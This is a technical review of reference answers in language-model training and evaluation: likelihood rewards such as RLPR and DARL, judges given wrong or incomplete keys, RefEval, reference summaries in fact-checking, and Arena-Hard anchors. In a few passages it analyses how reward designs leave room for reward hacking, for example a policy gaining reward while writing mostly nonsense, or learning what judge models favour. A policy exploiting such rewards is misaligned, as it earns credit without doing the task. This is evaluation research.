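Longer references are harder to score by likelihood, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and one unlikely token can make the whole product very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. In the paper's example, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and slightly better reasoning raises the first to 0.05. The product rises fivefold, from about 0.006 to 0.03, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning. If "Canberra" scores 0.6 without reasoning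 and 0.7 with it, the reward is 0.1, the part contributed by the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks, all with checkable answers. It averaged 53.6, compared with 52.0 for General Reasoner, which uses a specially trained verifier, and 49.4 for their reproduction of VeriFree. The results are good evidence that a policy's own probabilities can replace a marker when answers can be checked, but this evidence doesn't extend to stories or advice.

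### Ten acceptable answers and one reference

Suppose a prompt has exactly ten acceptable answers, and one of them is the reference. A policy that writes each of the ten equally often gives the reference a probability of 0.1, while one that always writes the reference gives it a probability of 1. Both policies always produce an acceptable answer, but the second gets ten times the reward. A third policy that writes the reference 20% of the time and nonsense the other 80% would get a reward of 0.2, twice that of the first policy.

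Averaging over tokens shrinks these gaps but doesn't fix the problem. Suppose the ten answers are stories of 40 tokens, each with a different first token. After the reference's first token, the varied policy has only one possible story to continue, so it gives each of the remaining 39 tokens a probability of 1. Its average is (0.1 + 39)/40, or about 0.98. If the third policy's nonsense never begins with the reference's first token, its average is (0.2 + 39)/40, which is also about 0.98. The reward is then nearly the same for a policy that always succeeds and one that fails four times in five.

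VeriFree and RLPR score how likely the reference answer is given the policy's reasoning, not the answer the policy would have written. This works for "What is 17 times 24?", where sound reasoning makes "408" more likely. But for the story about a lost key, suppose the reference is the piano story and the policy plans the crow story. The more thoroughly it plans, the less likely the piano story becomes and the lower the reward. The plan with the highest reward would mention a grandmother, a piano and the hem of a dress, which nothing in the prompt suggests.

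Zhou and colleagues report that a single reference can provide enough signal even when several answers are valid. This is plausible when the valid answers are different ways of writing the same thing, since reasoning that leads to "1.6" will usually make "8/5" more likely too. But reasoning that leads to one story does not make a different valid story more likely in the same way.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, propose a remedy. They argue that likelihood rewards make a policy overfit to the reference, especially in writing, and they add a bonus for departing from it within limits:

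$$\bar{r} = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right], \qquad \Delta = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $r$ is the average probability of an answer's tokens given the reasoning, $y^*$ is the reference and $y$ is the policy's own answer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$ controls how far the answer's score may differ from the reference's. For example, when $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 4$, if the reference scores 0.8 and the policy's answer scores 0.7, the difference of 0.1 is within the limit of 0.2 and the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.45. If the policy's answer scores 0.5, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the limit and the reward stays at 0.40. Huang and colleagues reason that when the same reasoning makes both answers likely, the two probably agree in content and differ in wording.

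The crow story would gain nothing from this. After planning the crow story, the policy might score it 0.6 and the piano story 0.2. The difference $\Delta$ would be 0 because the policy's own answer is the more probable of the two, and the total reward would be only 0.1. *DARL* therefore encourages new wordings of the reference more than new answers. Its diversity test also concerned wording. DeepSeek-V3 rephrased the reference answers, and the researchers found that *DARL* assigned these rephrasings higher probability than RLPR did.

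Huang and colleagues report that *DARL* improved writing by 3.35 points on WritingBench, as scored by a critic model. But they trained the policy on 77,700 reasoning questions, so the gain doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on stories with one reference story each. On six reasoning benchmarks, *DARL* raised the Qwen policy's average from 50.0 to 51.3, mostly because of gains on one mathematics competition. The Llama policy's average rose by only 0.1.

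### When a judge contradicts the key

A judge that reads answers avoids the problem with wording, but it also draws on facts it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those facts conflict with the reference answer. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about a famous goalkeeper, this might mean replacing Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who never played football. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a more believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

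For each question they wrote two full-sentence responses, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the swapped reference. They then asked 13 judges to mark both responses against each key. The judges' task was to decide whether a response matched the key they had been given, whatever the truth. These are the results for several judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps:

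| Judge | Accuracy with original key (%) | Accuracy with swapped key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Half of the responses matched the key, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found the steepest drop where the response agreed with the swapped key, so judges often rejected responses that plainly matched. Some judges scored about 35%, so they must also have accepted responses that contradicted the key. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, with GPT-4o falling from 99.1% to 77.1% on the same dataset.

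To test whether the judges' own knowledge was responsible, the researchers found questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new key. The gap between the original and swapped keys almost disappeared. So the judges could follow an incorrect key as long as it matched their own answer. Swapping in famous people caused more errors than swapping in obscure ones.

More detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step did not solve the problem, and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5 lost less than three points of accuracy on every dataset, although Lee and colleagues describe the loss as substantial for all the judges. The version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost far less than the ordinary version. The problem may therefore be smaller for current judges than the averages suggest.

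In other experiments, judges showed the opposite weakness and followed references that were wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) concerns tool calls, in which a model passes values such as dates or account numbers to another program. When researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one, four judges on two benchmarks accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. A judge can't get the right account number from its training, so it has little to check the reference against.

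This explanation fits physics marking less well. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the judges could mark structured questions well without a solution, but when given a deliberately false one, they followed it and sometimes gave almost no marks to correct answers. A worked solution may influence a judge more than a single name does, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

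Both weaknesses can harm a policy in training. If the key contains an error and the judge follows it, the policy learns the error. If the key is more recent than the judge's training data and the judge ignores it, the policy loses reward when its answers are up to date. Developers can find out which problem is more likely by swapping some references and checking the verdicts.

### Correct answers that the key leaves out

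Even an accurate key can be incomplete. Many datasets list several accepted answers to each question, but the lists can omit valid phrasings and, for some questions, other correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer questions from three datasets, and human annotators judged 141 of the answers correct or incorrect. Exact matching against the lists rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which only required a listed answer to appear somewhere in the response, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted two wrong ones.

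A language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase of a listed answer, but it can't use the list to confirm a correct answer that the list omits. Among 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge with the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. They also examined 26 answers that a dataset had labelled incorrect but their annotators found correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with facts retrieved for the question.

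Such errors can lead developers to make bad choices. Feng and colleagues used the labels to choose rules for estimating each answer's chance of being right, so that a system could withhold answers it was unsure of. The rules that looked best under exact matching did worse, under human labels, than the models' own stated confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the procedure with new questions, the loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

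The choice between two reasonable references can also change a score. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored one annotator's multilingual output against two references and got 91.62 with the first and 86.67 with the second. The gap was 7.55 points in Hindi and too small to distinguish from chance in Swedish.

Feng and colleagues' remedy is a grader called FactForm, which accepts answers that match the key and checks the rest against evidence from Wikipedia. It searches for that evidence using only the question, so that the answer can't influence what it finds. They tested it on new answers, 384 of which human annotators had labelled correct or incorrect. On average, the best judge using references alone took 0.198 off the score of a correct answer, compared with 0.082 for FactForm. But FactForm also gave wrong answers more credit, 0.073 on average compared with 0.027. That trade-off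 may be good for measuring accuracy, but it is riskier in training because it leaves more room for reward hacking.

Evidence from Wikipedia would not help with the lost-key prompt, because no outside source could confirm that a story missing from the list was acceptable.

### Judging without a key

Despite these faults, judges usually do much worse on factual questions without an answer key. In 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench, tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of responses in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Asking it to work out the problem while judging reduced the failures to 6, but it could still copy mistakes from the responses. GPT-4 could already solve most of these problems on its own. When the researchers had it solve each one before seeing the responses, then gave it that solution as a reference,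 the failures fell to 3.

Current judges are far better at school mathematics, but they still tend to accept wrong answers elsewhere. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to incorrect answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts. The new verdicts generally agreed with human judgements on the subset that people had marked. The paper recommends that developers check a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

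A key helps partly because comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that a model with a reference could often mark an answer correctly even when it had answered the question wrongly itself. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an unaided judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 0.645 on questions with a single answer. Giving the judge relevant knowledge raised this to 0.852, and giving it the reference answer raised it to 0.919. The paper notes that some of the second gain is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

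A judge that has the reference answer can still overstate a policy's accuracy. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, of which only 20.4% were correct. With the reference, the judge Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of correct ones. It therefore accepted about 19 correct and 14 wrong answers per 100, which gave a measured accuracy of 32.5%. Without the reference, neither Qwen3-8B nor a larger 14-billion-parameter model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

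Small judges can sometimes match large ones when they have a reference answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast models built to give verdicts without long reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with a reference, not significantly different statistically from Anthropic's Opus. The benefit disappeared on tests of precise instruction-following, where many responses can satisfy the same request. On these tests, one small judge scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist of requirements.

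## The reference as example: when it helps a judge and when it misleads

Giving a judge the piano story as an example might help it choose between the crow story and a dull one, because the example shows how much two sentences can convey. But the judge might also mark the crow story down for having no piano. Experiments from 2026 found both effects. In one, a good example made weak judges noticeably better at choosing between two responses. In another, a correct news summary led a judge to report errors in sentences that were true.

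### A third answer in the prompt

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested a judging prompt called RefEval. The judge reads an instruction, a reference output and two candidate outputs, and replies only with the label of the better candidate. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, then lists six points. Candidates should follow the instruction precisely, without unrelated material, and be brief unless the instruction asks for an explanation. They should also be free of factual errors, which the judge can check against the reference. The judge should work out how the reference succeeds and how closely each candidate matches it. It should discourage content that goes beyond the reference, and it should ignore the order of the candidates.

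The points about matching the reference and going beyond it make the example partly an answer key. If the piano story were the reference, they would count against the crow, the jail and the sheriff's soup. A second prompt, RefMatch, goes further. The judge decides only which output is more similar to the reference, but is told that shared words don't count if the output ignores the instruction.

The researchers used 11 open models as judges, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GLM families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which they considered more capable than any of the 11, wrote the references. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and its accuracy was the share of its verdicts that matched those of human annotators.

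The pairs came from five datasets. The table shows the judges' average accuracy with a plain prompt from an earlier study, with the researchers' own reference-free prompt, and with RefEval.

| Dataset | Pairs | What the judges compared | Plain prompt (%) | Own prompt, no reference (%) | RefEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 100 | Responses that differ clearly in quality | 83.1 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
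| LLMBar-Adversarial | 319 | A good response and a worse one with surface appeal | 61.7 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| MTBench | 200 | Replies in conversations of several turns | 74.6 | 70.9 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum | 411 | Summaries written to specific instructions | 70.2 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| HREF | 355 | Classification, closed questions, extraction, generation and rewriting | 72.0 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
| Average of the five | | | 72.3 | 73.7 | 79.1 |

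Most of these tasks are less open-ended than writing a story. The researchers left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because judging them is more subjective. They kept only the InstruSum pairs on which all annotators agreed. References helped most on HREF and LLMBar-Adversarial, where one response often departs from the instruction in a way that a correct example would make clear.

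On MTBench, which includes writing and role-play, the benefit of using a reference depends on the baseline. RefEval scored 5.8 points higher than the researchers' own reference-free prompt, but that prompt did unusually badly on this dataset. HREF's reference-free prompt reached 76.5%, only 0.2 points below RefEval.

### Separating the prompt from the reference

RefEval was 6.8 points more accurate than the plain prompt, but it differed from it in wording as well as in having a reference. Other results from Shi and colleagues help to separate the two changes:

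| | No reference (%) | Reference from GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| The researchers' prompt | 73.7 | 79.1 |

The new wording alone added 1.4 points. Pasting a reference into the plain prompt, with little guidance on how to use it, added 1.7. Making both changes added more than twice the sum of these gains, so most of the benefit came from combining a reference with instructions for using it. With the prompts that came with HREF, which give less explicit guidance, adding a reference produced a similarly small gain, from 72.5% to 74.8%.

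The table suggests that the reference raised the score of a judge able to use it by 5.4 points. The paper's scores for individual judges average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with one, which implies a slightly smaller gain of 4.2 points. The real gain is probably four or five points.

Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B scored 47.0% with the plain prompt, below the 50% that guessing would give. Its score rose to 61.2% with the new wording and 69.6% with the reference. Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate judge to begin with, rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% when it received the reference. According to an appendix, RefEval improved every judge, but the accompanying table shows Qwen-2.5-14B falling from 83.3% to 82.4%.

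Judges also agreed with each other more often when they had a reference, with two judges choosing the same response 81.4% of the time, compared with 76.6% without one. Some of that agreement may reflect shared bias, because every judge read the same reference and could favour responses that resembled it.

### Who writes the reference

If a reference works by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks, a judge should gain little from a reference it wrote itself. GPT-4o, a strong judge, roughly fit this pattern when it used its own references. Its accuracy was 87.6% with RefEval and 86.8% with the researchers' reference-free prompt. Accuracy fell to 84.6% with RefMatch, which had GPT-4o look mainly for resemblance to its own answer.

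The weaker judges also wrote their own references, using the plain prompt. They averaged 73.3% with these, compared with 74.0% with GPT-4o's references and 72.3% with none. GPT-4o's better references therefore added only 0.7 points over the judges' own, though a prompt with clearer guidance might have widened the gap.

References from models weaker than the judge can also help, which is harder to explain by the knowledge they add. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% as a judge without a reference and 85.6% with one from GPT-4o. References from Tulu-2-7B, a small older model, barely helped, raising the score to 83.4%. But references from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo raised it to 85.0%, three-quarters of the gain from GPT-4o's. Mistral Nemo was a much worse judge than Llama-3.1-70B, so it probably knew less. Its references may have helped by drawing attention to details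 on which the candidate answers disagreed.

Adding references raised accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% with one to 82.3% with five. Judges compared each pair of responses several times, each time with a reference from a different leading model, and the final verdict was decided by majority vote. If judges had often rejected good responses for differing from the one reference, a wider range of references should have helped more. But the five models may have written similar answers, so the judges may have seen only a small part of the range of acceptable answers.

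The evidence that strong judges benefit from human references is thin. In this experiment, an expert who was also a co-author edited references that GPT-4o had written, although the paper's abstract describes them as human-written. The expert edited only 23, all for pairs in LLMBar-Adversarial that GPT-4o had misjudged, without seeing the candidate responses or the human labels. GPT-4o's accuracy on the dataset then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five of the 319 pairs.

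Because the researchers had picked pairs that GPT-4o got wrong, its score on them had more room to rise than to fall. Another table in the paper lists GPT-4o at 88.9% on the same dataset with its own unedited references, and compared with that score, the edited references would give no gain. The edited references also raised the scores of GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B by about two points each. Those results are more persuasive, but they come from the same 23 edits.

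### Training a model that judges itself

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to choose training data for two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They took 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback and had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference for each, for about 40 dollars in total. First they fine-tuned each policy to imitate the references.

Next, each policy wrote five responses to every instruction. A copy of the same policy compared all ten possible pairs with access to the reference, making 600,000 comparisons per policy. The responses with the best and worst average results became a training pair for DPO. The policy thus improved by training on its own judgements, but it still depended on a stronger model for the references.

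The researchers tested the policies on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares a policy's responses with GPT-4's. Higher scores are better. In the last row, ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data, chose the DPO pairs without seeing references.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
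| Starting policy | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with self-judging and no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

DPO with RefEval improved on fine-tuning by 16.5 to 21.2 points, but most of that improvement came from DPO rather than the reference. Self-judging without a reference already added 11.6 to 16.3 points. The reference added another 2.3 to 5.6, and for the smallest of these gains, Qwen on Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals overlap.

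The comparison with ArmoRM is more impressive, because a policy with 7 or 8 billion parameters, given one good answer to each instruction, chose training pairs about as well as that specialised reward model. Older measures of similarity to the reference did much worse, and Llama reached only 56.4 on AlpacaEval when trained on pairs chosen with ROUGE. The reference evidently helps more when a judge reads it than when it is used only to count shared words.

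Judging with references helped both policies substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably but Qwen much less. The researchers suggest that a model needs more thorough training to use a reference well on open-ended tasks, since the Llama policy had already gone through its developer's full training.

They also repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-judging without a reference, RefEval added 16.6 points on Arena-Hard, which emphasises coding and mathematics, but only 1.8 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended requests. Language models, not people, assign these benchmark scores, so a policy could have gained partly by learning the kind of writing those judges score highly.

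### A correct summary beside the article

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Nitish Kumar and two colleagues at the company Hosho had a judge list the errors in one news summary at a time, rather than choose between candidates. The 310 summaries came from FRANK, a public dataset in which human annotators labelled each sentence as factually correct or incorrect. FRANK also supplies the original articles and a human-written reference summary of each.

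The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed each summary three times, and the researchers counted a complaint if it appeared in any review. A small language model matched each complaint to a sentence. The researchers kept the judge and the instructions the same and changed only the material that accompanied the summary. The table shows results for 632 sentences, about half of them incorrect. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the correct and incorrect sentences.

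| Material beside the summary | Incorrect sentences flagged (%) | Correct sentences flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 80 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95 | 85 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84 | 31 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93 | 70 | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged nearly everything. With the article, it could verify that many of the sentences were true, and false alarms fell from 80% to 31%. Adding the reference summary then raised false alarms to 70% and erased about three-quarters of the improvement in balanced accuracy. Precision, the share of complaints that were justified, rose from 0.544 to 0.739 with the article and fell to 0.579 after the reference was added.

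Suppose an article reports that a fire closed a bridge, that nobody was hurt and that the council will repair the bridge in May. The reference summary mentions the closure and the lack of injuries. Another summary mentions the closure and the repairs. Both are accurate, but a judge that checks the second against the reference will find no support for the repairs. If it relies on the reference more than the article, it will mark the mention of repairs as an error.

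The researchers suggest why the judge might do this even when it has the article. A reference summary is about the same length and form as the summary under review, so the two are easy to compare. Checking a claim against an article requires finding the relevant passage, and there may not be one. They present this as an interpretation because they measured only the verdicts.

The reference alone didn't help either. With it, the judge scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 with no material, a difference within the noise. The judge was already flagging 93% of the incorrect sentences, so it could improve mainly by accepting more of the correct ones. To do that, it needed evidence that they were true, and a short summary contains such evidence for only some of them.

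Two further runs gave nearly the same results for both conditions that included a reference. With stricter matching of complaints to sentences, giving the judge the reference also ranked slightly below giving it no material. But the finding comes from one dataset and one judge, and no person checked the matching.

In the wider study, the researchers wrote down 37 predictions in advance and divided them into 83 testable clauses. They tested 81 of these, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set. Both predictions about reference summaries succeeded. The first was that there would be at least 15 points more false alarms with the reference than with the article, and the actual difference was 54.

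When the researchers wrote that prediction, they had already seen the results with the article and with no material. They had also seen the result with the reference alone before they predicted the result with both. Outsiders can't confirm the dates, because the researchers stored the predictions in a private repository without an independent timestamp. The size of the effect and the repeated runs are therefore stronger evidence for the result than the predictions are.

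### A question with one correct answer

On the single-answer questions, a reference raised the same judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. The test used 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and fabricated responses. The judge scored about 0.05 higher with both the reference and a passage containing the relevant knowledge than with the passage alone, so in this experiment the reference helped even when the judge already had the source.

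The baseline of 0.645 makes the reference look more useful than it was. When *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* removed the question and showed the judge only the answer, balanced accuracy rose to 0.790. Measured against this better baseline, the reference improved balanced accuracy by 0.129 rather than 0.274. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. The researchers suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer and use that as a reference, but they couldn't isolate the cause because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

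Detecting fabricated answers is a fairer test, because a correct answer repeats the reference. The judge caught 88.2% of fabricated answers when given the reference and 85.0% when given the passage. The researchers ran this experiment after their planned ones and didn't predict the result beforehand, but two repeats gave almost identical scores.

### Choosing between two answers or finding errors in one

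In RefEval, the judge picks the better of two responses, while in the news experiment it had to list the errors in one. This difference could matter because a judge's unfair penalties may cancel out in a comparison. Suppose summary A deserves 8 points and summary B deserves 5, and the judge takes off a point for every sentence the reference doesn't support. If each summary has two such sentences, all of them correct, A still wins by 6 to 3. But a judge listing errors would report four that don't exist.

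The InstruSum results fit this account. Each item includes a source document, an instruction and two summaries. Giving the judge a reference summary raised its accuracy in choosing between the two from 71.0% to 74.5%. The instructions specify things like length and focus, so a good reference probably shares more content with other good summaries than it would for an ordinary news article.

However, the benefit remains when the judge sees only one response at a time. Shi and colleagues also had the 11 judges rate single responses from 1 to 5, then counted the higher-rated one as the winner. Average accuracy was 67.8% with a plain prompt and 73.6% with a version of RefEval, though the wording of the prompt may account for some of the difference. The penalties could still cancel, because the researchers compared the two ratings afterwards.

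They couldn't cancel in the HaluEval experiment, because the judge marked each answer right or wrong separately, but the reference still helped. Comparing responses may protect a judge from the harm a reference can do, but judging one response at a time isn't enough to make a reference harmful.

### Supplying knowledge or replacing the source

A reference might help when it gives the judge new information and do harm when it displaces a better source. For many of the instructions in the RefEval datasets, the judge had only its training to draw on, so a correct answer from GPT-4o could fill a gap in its knowledge. Weak judges have more of these gaps, and they gained the most. In the news experiment, the article already contained every fact the judge needed, and the reference could only repeat some of them.

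This accounts for much of the difference between the two experiments, but it doesn't easily explain two results. In HaluEval, the reference improved the judge's verdicts even when the judge also had the passage with the relevant knowledge. In the news experiment, the judge could learn some things about the article only from the reference, yet its verdicts didn't improve. The judge's conclusions from what the reference left out mattered more than what the reference included.

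*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also tested the judge on answers to questions from another dataset, RAGTruth, but gave it a source document that belonged to a different question. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9, compared with 7.5 when the judge had the right document. The judge seems to have treated the lack of support as evidence of an error, even though a document about something else can't show that a claim is false.

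### When missing from the reference means wrong

Whether a difference from the reference indicates a fault in the response depends on the task. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the response names another city, the response is wrong. In LLMBar-Adversarial, the worse response often contains attractive material that the instruction didn't ask for, so material missing from a good reference is a useful warning sign. In a news summary, a missing fact usually means only that the two writers chose different facts, and for the lost-key prompt a difference is no evidence of a fault.

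RefEval's prompt includes an instruction to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which seems to have helped on its datasets. Shi and colleagues tried a variant called RefEval-Rules, in which the judge decides whether an output is as effective as the reference and doesn't penalise extra content for being absent from it. The variant averaged 75.2%, compared with 79.1% for RefEval. It was 7.7 points worse on LLMBar-Adversarial and 7.8 on HREF, but only 0.7 on MTBench. A version of RefMatch without the penalty also did worse than the original, at 76.2% against 77.7%. These gaps aren't a clean measure of the penalty's effect, because the variants differed from the originals in other ways, and the RefMatch variant also made the judge reason first.

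The instructions may have mattered just as much in the news experiment, but outsiders can't check, because the Hosho researchers provide their judging prompts only on request. They describe the prompts as identical apart from the block of accompanying material. If the prompt told the judge to report any claim that this material didn't support, the judge was following instructions when it flagged accurate sentences that the reference left out, and the prompt would need to be improved. If the prompt presented the reference as one good summary among many, the judge made the mistake on its own, and a better judge would be needed.

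A direct test would repeat the news experiment but tell the judge that a claim can be correct even if the reference omits it. Another would run RefEval on stories or advice, with and without the penalty for extra content. Until someone runs such tests, the safest way to use an example on an open-ended task is to show the judge the level of quality expected and tell it not to look for the same content. Even this use has only indirect support, because neither experiment measured how well judges choose between stories.

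### Long explanations with a reference

A reference doesn't make long answers easy to judge, even when the judge should look for the reference's content in them. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,323 comparisons between paragraph-length answers in English and Chinese. The questions came from exam papers and a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and experts checked every reference. One question is why drinking more fluid doesn't make the pain of kidney stones worse. The reference explains that extra urine helps to push the stone out. One response gives a roughly similar mechanism, while the other says that the pain does get worse and describes a hospital stay.

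Every judge saw the reference and could choose either response or call a tie. People with doctorates agreed with the benchmark's labels 79.9% of the time on average. The best automatic judge in the main comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached 60.9%, and GPT-5 later reached 62.5%. ROUGE scored 52.6%. The language models were especially unlikely to call ties. Of the comparisons that annotators had labelled as ties, GPT-4o called only 9.2% of the English ones and 14.6% of the Chinese ones ties.

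Fan and colleagues found that the models mostly failed to identify key points or discount irrelevant and incorrect material. Better training may help, since reinforcement learning on the English comparisons raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 60.6% to 68.6%. The main results don't include judges without a reference, so they don't show how much the reference helped. The annotators also chose whichever response covered more of the reference's key information. This standard makes sense for an exam, but it would fail the crow story for the same reason an answer key would.

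*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* shows that a very small model can learn to make this kind of comparison. The paper introduces PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters that reads a reference and a response and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on about 19,000 examples, each with a response rated for quality from 1 to 5.

PrefBERT's scores were then used as the reward in GRPO for a policy with 3 billion parameters, on questions and instructions whose reference answers averaged 185 words. GPT-4 rated the policy's responses 3.59 out of 5 before training and 3.98 afterwards. Training with ROUGE as the reward instead lowered the rating to 3.37. A reward model that was 20 times the size of PrefBERT and didn't use references produced a policy that scored 3.99. The references therefore made it possible to use a much smaller reward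 model, but they didn't produce a better policy.

The same references, many of which came from Reddit users or an older OpenAI model, were useful for comparison but poor examples to imitate. Fine-tuning the policy directly on them lowered its rating to 2.59, whereas fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's answers greatly improved the policies in the RefEval study.

PrefBERT's input doesn't include the prompt, however. With the piano story as the reference, it couldn't use the user's request for a story about a lost key to distinguish the crow story, which met the request, from an elegant story about a grandmother's umbrella, which did not.

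## Which answer to compare against: the Arena-Hard anchor experiment

When a judge decides whether a new answer is better than a reference answer, the developer has to choose how good the reference should be. A brilliant story about a lost key and a competent one are both acceptable references, but the judge would sort new stories differently depending on which one it compared them with. The best evidence on this choice comes from benchmarks that rank models by comparing their answers.

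### Why benchmarks use one anchor

Comparing every pair of $M$ models takes $M(M-1)/2$ comparisons per prompt, or 231 for 22 models. Many benchmarks therefore choose one model as the anchor and compare each other model's answers only with the anchor's. This takes $M-1$ comparisons per prompt, or 21 for 22 models.

AlpacaEval works this way. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, that reads a model's response and the anchor's response to each of 805 instructions and outputs the probability that the model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. According to the documentation for the *alpaca eval* software, the first anchor was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and version 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo.

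*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts selected from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The judge compares each model's answer with the answer of a fixed anchor model and gives one of five verdicts. Either assistant can be "significantly better" or "slightly better", or the two can tie (wording as reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, 2026). The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 judgements. A Bradley–Terry calculation turns these into an estimated win rate against the anchor, which scores 50 by definition. The first anchor was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and three of the 36 models on the first leaderboard scored above it.

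The Arena-Hard judge also writes its own answer to the prompt before giving a verdict (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Arena-Hard therefore uses two reference answers: the anchor's response, which the judge compares with the answer being evaluated, and the judge's own answer, which serves as an example.

Version 2 of Arena-Hard has 500 hard prompts, mostly technical, and 250 creative writing prompts. In the results that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces, the anchor is OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. OpenAI's larger o3 model scored 86.8 against o3-mini and 92.4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

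Weak models bunch together at the other end of the scale. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports Arena-Hard scores for 12 models, all between 0.6 and 12.0. Three of them scored exactly 4.9, though they scored −13.4, −16.3 and −17.5 on another benchmark, WildBench. Some of the WildBench difference may be noise, but Arena-Hard could hardly have detected a real difference between these models.

### Testing 22 anchors

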